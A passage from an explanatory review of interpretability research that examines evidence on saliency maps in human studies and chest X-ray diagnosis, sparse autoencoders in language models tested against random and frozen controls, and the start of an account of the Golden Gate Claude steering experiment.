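- Biessmann and Refiano (2019) compared guided backpropagation and another method with the plain gradient, and found that the explanations helped.
- Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found a benefit from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels.
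- Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) found that adding gradient maps to a prediction did not help.
- Shen and Huang (2020) asked people to guess which wrong label a classifier had given. Borowski and colleagues cite this study, which included Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, as an example of explanations having a negative effect.

Counting positive and negative results can't settle whether saliency maps work, because the tasks differ too much. For instance, to guess which wrong label the network gave, people need to know what it confused the object with, but a map shows only where the evidence was. A map that highlights a dog's head fits "fox" and "wolf" equally well. It makes more sense to test whether a particular map helps with a particular task, by comparing people who have the map with people who don't.

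### Did people know when they were right?

If striking pictures create a false feeling of understanding, people who see them should be confident even when their answers are wrong. Participants in these experiments rated their confidence on a three-point scale, which allows a partial check of this prediction.

In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, participants were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images, and they were much more often highly confident in their correct answers. They also rated how intuitive they found synthetic images for three units that the researchers had chosen as interpretable. The ratings varied widely, and the average was neutral. Some participants found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret.

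But when people relied on synthetic images, their confident answers were generally about as likely to be wrong as their unconfident ones. In the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, highly confident answers were more accurate than unconfident ones for almost every network when people used photographs, but for two networks at most when they used synthetic images.

None of these participants saw a caption such as "dog detector" or read an article about what the network had learned, either of which might make a picture more persuasive. The published images therefore probably gave readers more confidence than these experiments suggest.

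The evidence of misplaced confidence is stronger for saliency maps. Chu and colleagues found that faulty maps did not reduce people's trust in the classifier. In Biessmann and Refiano's experiment, people were most confident when shown maps made by guided backpropagation, a method that had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights.

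## Practical use: saliency maps in medicine and in finding faulty models

Researchers have studied the practical use of saliency maps most closely in medical imaging, where a convincing but wrong picture could harm a patient. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, write that many large vendors of chest X-ray software show doctors where a suspected disease is. Saliency maps are attractive for this because the network can learn from diagnoses alone, without outlines of the disease, which take doctors a long time to draw. The maps are also supposed to help doctors notice when the network has based a diagnosis on the wrong part of the image, so that they distrust it. This requires the map to be accurate and the doctor to recognize when the highlighted area is wrong.

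### Comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and three others outlined them separately, to show how closely one group of experts matches another. The researchers measured the overlap between outlines as

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one of them

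They also measured the hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the radiologists' outline. If the radiologists outline 100 pixels and the map marks those plus 300 others, the overlap is only 0.25, but the brightest point may still fall inside the outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap was about a quarter lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, and it did worst on lung lesions. It did especially poorly on small or irregular shapes, probably because its map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square about 140 pixels across.

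Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight saliency methods with a much cruder alternative, a single mask used for every patient. They made the mask by averaging the abnormality outlines from all their training and validation scans. They scored each map by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks every diseased pixel above every healthy one.

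| | Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average mask for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, was the only method to beat the average mask. The researchers also randomized the networks' weights and compared maps from two separately trained networks with the same design. The next table lists the diseases for which each method passed.

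| Method | Beat the average mask | Changed enough with random weights | Similar after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
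| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both |

No method passed every test, and the one that located disease best failed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation passed that test here, although it had failed in the 2018 experiments. This may be because of how the threshold was set. To pass, a map had to change at least as much as the maps of two different patients differ. Chest X-rays all have similar outlines, so a method that mostly traces edges produces similar maps for different patients and has a low threshold to meet.

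Other comparisons with experts have given mixed results. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had made them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

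### A bad map or a bad network?

A saliency map can differ from the area a radiologist marks and still correctly show what the network used. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a network could learn to diagnose the condition by detecting the tube. A faithful map would then highlight the tube, and it would score badly against the radiologist's marking because much of the tube may lie outside the diseased area.

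Saporta and colleagues note that a low score can come from a network that relies on the wrong part of the image, from a map that misrepresents what the network relies on, or from both. In one of their results, the network was excellent at recognizing that a patient had a medical device such as a tube (0.969 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5), but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have used clues other than the device, or Grad-CAM may have failed to highlight what the network used.

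The retraining comparison has the same problem. Maps that differ may each be faithful to their own network, as with the heart-recording networks in the section on mathematical limits. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate a disease use a network trained to do that. This is sensible, but such a network doesn't show what another network used for its diagnosis.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

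Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, avoided some of this uncertainty by using models they knew were biased. They gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes.

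Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. The accuracies below are the baseline plus the reported changes.

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | | 73.0% |
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | 75.9% |
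| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | 63.9% |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased predictions, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done better without the biased model.

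In this case the maps seem to have contained a warning. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article by Malcom and Smith, describes a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. But a doctor who sees a bright patch over a bone can't work out that the model is using the patient's age without suspecting that a model might do such a thing, and Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased. Better training or an explanation in words might therefore help.

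Saliency maps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map to the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this increase was not significant. The review also describes a survey of 97 clinicians who gave Grad-CAM high ratings for trust and clarity, but such ratings can't show whether the maps improved diagnoses. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

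### Can a map warn of a mistake at a new hospital?

Networks often do worse at a new hospital, partly because they have learned quirks of their training scans. A saliency map could still be useful there if it looked different when the network was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They trained both on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on other NIH patients and on patients in Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions.

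They measured whether a map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the map's total brightness inside the chest) / (share of the image the chest covers)

If 90% of the brightness falls on a chest that covers 60% of the image, E is 1.5. If the brightness is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. The researchers then tested how well E separated correct reports of disease from false alarms, and compared E with the network's confidence. In the table, 0.5 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

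| Convolutional network with Grad-CAM | Concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was only a modest guide, but it was better than the map at every site. The researchers built an error detector from two measures of confidence, tuned it on NIH patients, and then added E. They could exclude an improvement of more than 0.011 for both networks at all three sites. In Hanoi, adding E made the convolutional network's detector worse by 0.023. Maps concentrated on the chest had been slightly more likely to accompany false alarms at the NIH, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct reports.

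Much of this reversal probably came from the mix of diseases. For example, maps for an enlarged heart might always concentrate on the chest, while maps for another disease never do. If most false alarms at one hospital are for an enlarged heart and most at the other are for the second disease, E will be related to errors in opposite directions at the two hospitals, even if it doesn't separate correct from incorrect predictions for either disease alone.

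For this kind of convolutional network, there is also a mathematical reason not to treat the map as an independent witness. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its map M satisfies

sum of M over all positions = N · (class score − constant)

where N is the number of positions and M is scaled accordingly. The map shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed over the image. If something in the chest wrongly looks like disease to the network, it raises the score, and the map correctly places that evidence in the chest.

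Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomization test, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned, but they were still of little use for catching false alarms. However, E gives a map that marks the wrong part of the lung as high a score as one that marks the right part. A radiologist might notice the difference, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test radiologists.

### The horse photographs

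The best-known success of saliency maps is exposing a classifier that had learned to recognize horses partly by a copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, a study of classifiers that give the right answer for the wrong reason. The images in its dataset, PASCAL VOC, came from the photo site Flickr, and the horse pictures very often had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that the competition's organizers and participants had missed this for many years, and that an explanation of a single test image can expose it.

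This was an achievement because accuracy on the test photographs, which had the same tags, could not have revealed the problem. A map that highlights a line of text in the corner is also easy to understand, since the text clearly isn't part of a horse.

The name in the title comes from Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions around 1900. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing the face. Hiding the face is an intervention, and the equivalent for the classifier is to erase the tag from horse photographs and add it to other photographs. If the classifier relies on the tag, it should then miss some of the horses and label some of the other photographs as horses. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) instead reports training a new network on the same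 dataset and finding that a saliency map highlighted the tag again. That supports the original finding, but it is weaker evidence than an intervention because it relies on another saliency map.

Medical images contain similar shortcuts, many of them outside the diseased area. Besides chest tubes, Arun and colleagues mention signs that a technician used a portable X-ray machine, which suggests that the patient was already in the hospital. A network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. A saliency map might reveal a tube or a printed label, but a scanner can affect every pixel slightly, so the map may have no particular place to highlight.

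### Faults that researchers planted

Researchers trained networks with known faults to find out whether the horse case was typical. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), one network learned to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The researchers confirmed the fault without a saliency map, by testing the network on backgrounds with no animals in them. It still told sky from bamboo 97% of the time. Saliency maps did highlight the backgrounds.

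The maps were less useful for finding another common fault, wrong labels in the training data. The researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label, then compared maps of those pictures with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The structural similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a person would have had little chance of finding the mislabeled pictures from the maps.

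They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate whether a company should sell each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model, 2 for the one that used backgrounds and 1 for the one trained on wrong labels. Most participants noticed that the background model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended selling it. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

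In that study the background was large and plainly visible. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when nobody knows what to look for. They trained networks on dog photographs and on X-rays of hands and knees, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. To confirm each fault, they added the planted signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

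score = share of these images that switch to the class associated with the signal

For example, if adding the tag to 100 X-rays of adults' hands makes the network label 90 of them as children's, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal.

Saliency maps could detect the signal when it was visible and users knew what it was. They were less effective for blur. They also produced false alarms, highlighting signals that a normal network didn't use. A printed tag has sharp edges, so a method that partly traces edges may highlight it whether or not the network uses it.

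When the signal was unknown, the researchers could not reliably tell faulty networks from normal ones by their maps of ordinary images, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The user study, with 200 participants, supported this result. None of the explanations helped participants the researchers hadn't warned about possible signals. Only one method helped those they had warned, and only when the signal was visible. That method, which is not a saliency map, tests a network for a concept that the user names.

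*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. That could be true for a shortcut as obvious as the horse tag, but someone still has to look at the right photograph and recognize what is odd about its saliency map.

Planted faults make it much easier to locate the cause of a failure. If researchers know that a network relies on the background, a map that doesn't highlight the background is wrong. If the map does highlight it and a tester approves the model anyway, the problem lies with the tester or with how the map presents the information. But planted faults are unusually strong and simple. A real network might rely on a hospital tag only slightly, and only when the scan is otherwise unclear.

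### Finding a fault and ruling faults out

One revealing map can be enough to start an investigation, but no number of normal-looking maps proves that a network has no faults. Suppose a shortcut affects 1% of scans, and its effect is obvious in every map of those scans. The chance that someone who checks *n* random maps sees none of them is

0.99ⁿ

For 100 maps this is 37%. If the reviewer recognizes the problem only half the time, it rises to 61%. The calculation also doesn't cover faults that a map can't show, such as reliance on a slight blur.

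*"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* uses gradient maps as reassurance about its models, and gives five examples for one of them. In the scans of COVID-19 and other pneumonia, the model responded to cloudy patches and nodules in the lungs, which are plausible signs of disease. This is mildly encouraging, but if a shortcut affected one scan in ten, five random scans would all be free of it 59% of the time.

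A hospital that suspects a particular tag is affecting a network's diagnoses can add the tag to scans and count how many diagnoses change. To find faults that nobody has thought of, it can have radiologists label some of its own scans and count the network's mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues found this way that their convolutional network detected fewer than 1% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, down from 42% at the NIH. The network still ranked patients with edema above most others, so much of the problem was the cutoff for reporting the disease, which a saliency map doesn't show.

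## Random controls applied to sparse autoencoders in language models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have become a popular tool for interpreting language models. Their output, like that of the early image methods, is easy to find convincing. Since 2025, researchers have tested SAEs against random controls similar to those Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps.

### From activations to labeled directions

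A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it represents every token as a list of activations, *h*. An SAE tries to rebuild that list from a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to d_m. Its encoder gives each direction a strength, usually zero, and its decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

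Here the z's are the strengths and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes using many directions at once. A variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

In the toy network from the section on Microscope, a spaniel produced the activations (1, 0), a terrier (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct the car's activations by using both at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. If it also has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can use that direction alone at a strength of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with a separate direction for cars. But neither term in the training loss measures meaning or what the model does with its activations, so a lower loss doesn't show that a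 direction stands for anything.

To work out what a direction represents, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most strongly. Readers see a list of these texts under a short label, such as "legal terminology". The list resembles an OpenAI Microscope page, with text instead of photographs, and has the same weakness of showing only the strongest examples.

SAE researchers do have something that Microscope lacked, a routine test of whether the description predicts behavior. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give a typical recipe for this auto-interpretability score:

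1. Collect up to 15 texts that activate the direction most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give a second copy of the language model the description and 100 other texts. Half of them activate the direction, at varying strengths, and half don't.
4. Count how often it correctly says whether a text activates the direction.

If it sorts 90 of the 100 texts correctly, the score is 0.90, where guessing would give 0.50. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, points out that a low score can come from either a confusing direction or a bad description of a clear one. A high score can also be misleading, because a direction that responds only to the word "file" is very easy to describe and will score almost perfectly even if the model has learned nothing about files.

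### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the score depends on what a language model has learned. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained separate SAEs on several versions of each model:

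- the normal, trained model;
- models with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones, either throughout or everywhere except in the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the model's input and output);
- the model as it was before any training;
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared.

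They sampled 100 directions from each SAE and scored them with a variant of the recipe above, in which the language model is asked whether the right words in a text are highlighted. In many settings the trained and randomized models had similar scores, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as model size increased. The randomized models also tended to be closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

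The noise control had all the trained weights but no stable link between a word and its activations, and its directions were impossible to describe. The random models kept that link without any training. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the activations preserve a word's identity, which requires no learning.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models. For each direction, they took the texts that activated it most and measured how its activation was spread over different tokens:

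H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token *i*. A direction that responds only to "file" has an entropy *H* of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so directions in later layers were less tied to single words. In the randomized models it tended to stay low. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since a direction for eight punctuation marks would count as more abstract than one for the word "justice". Still, it picked up a difference that the auto-interpretability score had missed.

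### What a random network preserves

One reply is that the SAEs may have described the random models correctly. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few features out of many, x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix *W*. The output is

Wx = z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂) + …

The features now point in new directions, but the same few are active at the same strengths. An SAE trained on the output can find the same pattern as one trained on the input. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random networks with such steps still produced outputs that looked like sparse sums, sometimes more so than the inputs did. The researchers left open whether random language models mainly preserve structure already in text or add some of their own.

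Two earlier studies had found differences between trained and random models. In 2023 Anthropic ran the control on a one-layer language model. According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, many directions from the random version responded to single tokens such as "span" and "file". Others responded to arbitrary-looking subsets of contexts such as computer code, for which the researchers could not find sensible interpretations. The auto-interpretability scores also differed, which Heap and colleagues consider consistent with their own results on small models. In a 2024 study of models trained on chess games, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that chess is a poor guide to language. A rare word is meaningful, and its rarity makes it easy for a sparse code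 to find, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

Several replies in the thread, from early 2025, blamed the score. One observed that all three random-model directions shown as samples in the paper's appendix responded to single tokens, which are the easiest kind to label. Another bet that features from random networks would be qualitatively much worse. The entropy results largely support these replies. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming that SAEs capture nothing learned. The paper's title also changed, from "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers" in the first version to one about the metrics in the version accepted for the ICLR conference in 2026.

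But if the score is flawed, earlier papers that offered a high average score as evidence of learned concepts also need other evidence.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs find the right directions when the answer is known. They made artificial activations with 100 entries each by adding up about 20 features at a time, out of 3,200 random directions. They then trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 directions and the correct level of sparsity, and measured

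explained variance = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Each design recovered mostly the most common features.

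A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right parts. The test unrealistically assumes that features occur independently, but TopK again came closest to the true directions on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

On a real language model, partly random versions of TopK scored about as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues therefore think TopK's advantage is an artifact of the artificial data. That doesn't follow, because if the scores can't distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one, equal scores are no evidence that the trained one failed to find the true features.

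### Autoencoders with frozen parts

For the real model, they kept the language model fully trained and randomized part of the SAE instead. Each of their three controls removes a different kind of learning:

- Frozen decoder: the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns. A high score here can't be due to learned directions.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A high score here doesn't require directions far from where they started.
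- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what excites each direction, and only the threshold and the decoder learn. A high score here can't be due to learned activation patterns.

The main comparisons used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 directions. In the headline results, the controls scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On probing, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. Probing picks the single direction that best indicates a concept, such as a person's profession, and measures how well it predicts that concept. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. In this test, researchers swap the strengths of some directions between two inputs to change one fact without changing others. For example, they might swap strengths between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change the country but not the language.

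These figures come from different controls, as the full results for the BatchTopK design show:

| | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single control matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did badly on editing, where its score of 0.554 was not far above the roughly 0.5 expected from an edit that did nothing. This baseline is about 0.5 because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

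The soft-frozen decoder did best on editing, but it is also the least random. A direction can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a real feature and still satisfy the limit, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its similarity to that feature would be 0.6, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature, but a partial match can also be useful. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which allows only 0.31 of a feature, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These drops are small, so the directions apparently don't need to learn much to score well on these tests.

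The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for the lists of texts that readers see, because the encoder determines which texts activate a direction. The two decoder controls still let the encoder learn. Freezing the encoder revealed a large difference between trained and random. Only about 30% of the directions then scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, while the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88.

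"Match" also overstates some of the other results. Over two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the remaining cases don't show that the two were equal. Still, if the benchmark measures learned features, a trained SAE should beat a partly random one by a wide margin. On probing, the best control achieved about 86% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

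### The dead salmon and the null test

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, make these results part of a wider statistical argument. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. A scan contains thousands of spots, and if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 10,000 spots will produce about ten false alarms. Correcting for the number of tests removes the problem.

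Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability needs more than such a correction because many of its questions are not identifiable, meaning that the available data fit several incompatible explanations equally well. For example, if some activations are spread evenly over a flat surface, one SAE might describe them with a north–south and an east–west direction, and another with two diagonals. Both would reconstruct the data equally well, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which pair is right. Interventions can also be ambiguous if a network has redundant pathways.

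Their simplest remedy is a formal version of the random control. Researchers choose a measure *T* of how good an explanation is, apply the same method to *B* randomized networks, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, if none does as well as the trained one, and 3/21, or 0.14, if two do. Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

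They did not apply the test to SAEs, where the result would depend on the choice of *T*. Many of the models in Heap and colleagues' study might fail if *T* were the average auto-interpretability score, but the larger ones might well pass if it were token entropy in the later layers.

Méloux and colleagues call the null test a very low bar. They propose to go further and treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would say in advance which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and then report how uncertain it is. In an SAE study, they would have to report how much the dictionary changes between training runs, as well as the dictionary from a single run.

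### Answers from SAE researchers in 2026

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model, with different random starts. On average, a direction from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Many directions recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing stable directions damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable directions mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. As a group, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface.

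Researchers can use this to identify the directions that deserve more trust. It also partly supports the auto-interpretability score, since stable directions scored higher than unstable ones and were 4.5 times as likely to receive a perfect score.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the standard benchmarks and found flaws in several. Scores on two of them fell as SAEs trained for longer, and on artificial data one of them ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin also scored one fixed SAE repeatedly, on the same Gemma layer that Korznikov and colleagues used, and found that two auto-interpretability scores must differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is larger than that, so the trained SAEs were probably a little more interpretable. Chanin concludes that the field needs better benchmarks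 that use more datasets for each score.

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, goes further and concludes that current tools can't distinguish a trained dictionary from a matched baseline. That was too pessimistic by the end of the year, because some measures do separate them:

- *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, using photographs that people had labeled with concepts. Scores based on matching directions to those labels dropped sharply for both controls. Another measure rated the untrained SAE *above* the trained ones.
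- *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with a random one of the same size and sparsity. Its rule, written down before the test, was that the trained version had to be significantly ahead in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The paper concludes that the learned features carry the result.
- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in a model's raw activations, without an SAE. In randomized versions of two models, none of 175 features reached its threshold. In a third, 11 did.

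The second result is the most useful for SAEs because it measures performance on a task that the random dictionary had a fair chance of doing. But it covers only one kind of task, and a dictionary that works well for matching mathematical statements could still have misleading labels.

### How far the parallel with saliency maps goes

Heap and colleagues cite the 2018 tests as their model and follow the same logic, but Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations themselves, two maps of the same photograph, while Heap and colleagues compared average scores for two sets of directions. Two sets can have the same average score without sharing a single direction, so the result shows that the score is insensitive to training, but not that the SAE is. The entropy results suggest that the directions do change in later layers.

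The frozen controls have no counterpart in the 2018 tests, because they leave the language model fully trained. They are closer to the average mask in the chest X-ray study, a crude substitute that did better than most of the saliency methods. Comparing a method with a crude substitute shows how easy it is to score well on a benchmark. If a partly random SAE finds a direction for words about kindness, it is probably because the trained model's activations already contain that information.

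Yona and Greenfeld objected that a correct saliency map of a random network might highlight the digit too. Almost the same objection applies to random language models. Words are still present in a random model's activations, so a correct account of the model may well list single words. Binder and colleagues objected that noise does well on the saliency test, but that objection doesn't apply here because noise got the worst scores in Heap and colleagues' experiment.

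As with the 2018 tests, people may read more into the results than the researchers claimed. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The forum thread about the first version of Heap and colleagues' paper already included a question about the "SAE = dead salmon news".

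## Interventions and neuron claims in recent language-model demonstrations

Partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on several benchmarks, so a clear label on an SAE direction is weak evidence by itself. Changing the model and measuring what happens can provide better evidence. Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's attribution graphs and Goodfire's work on neurons are three well-known demonstrations since 2024 that did this. How much each one shows depends on how the researchers chose their examples, what simpler method they compared it with, whether their explanation predicted new cases, and what they changed.

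### Golden Gate Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. One of the roughly 34 million directions in the largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

The researchers first tested that description by having another Claude model rate about 1,000 of the direction's activations from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all fitted the description well, while weaker ones included text about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The researchers also tried the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. This direction was the most active on average in every language, which showed that it did not respond only to the English name.

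Then they clamped the direction, which means holding its strength at a fixed value α whatever the text. If *h* is the list of activations for a token, *d* the direction and *z* its current strength, the new activations are

h′ = h + (α − z)d

The rest of the activations stay the same, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. For example, if the direction *d* never exceeds a strength of 5 on ordinary text and is currently at 0, clamping it to ten times its maximum adds 50*d* to the activations. When clamped to ten times the maximum, the model started to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

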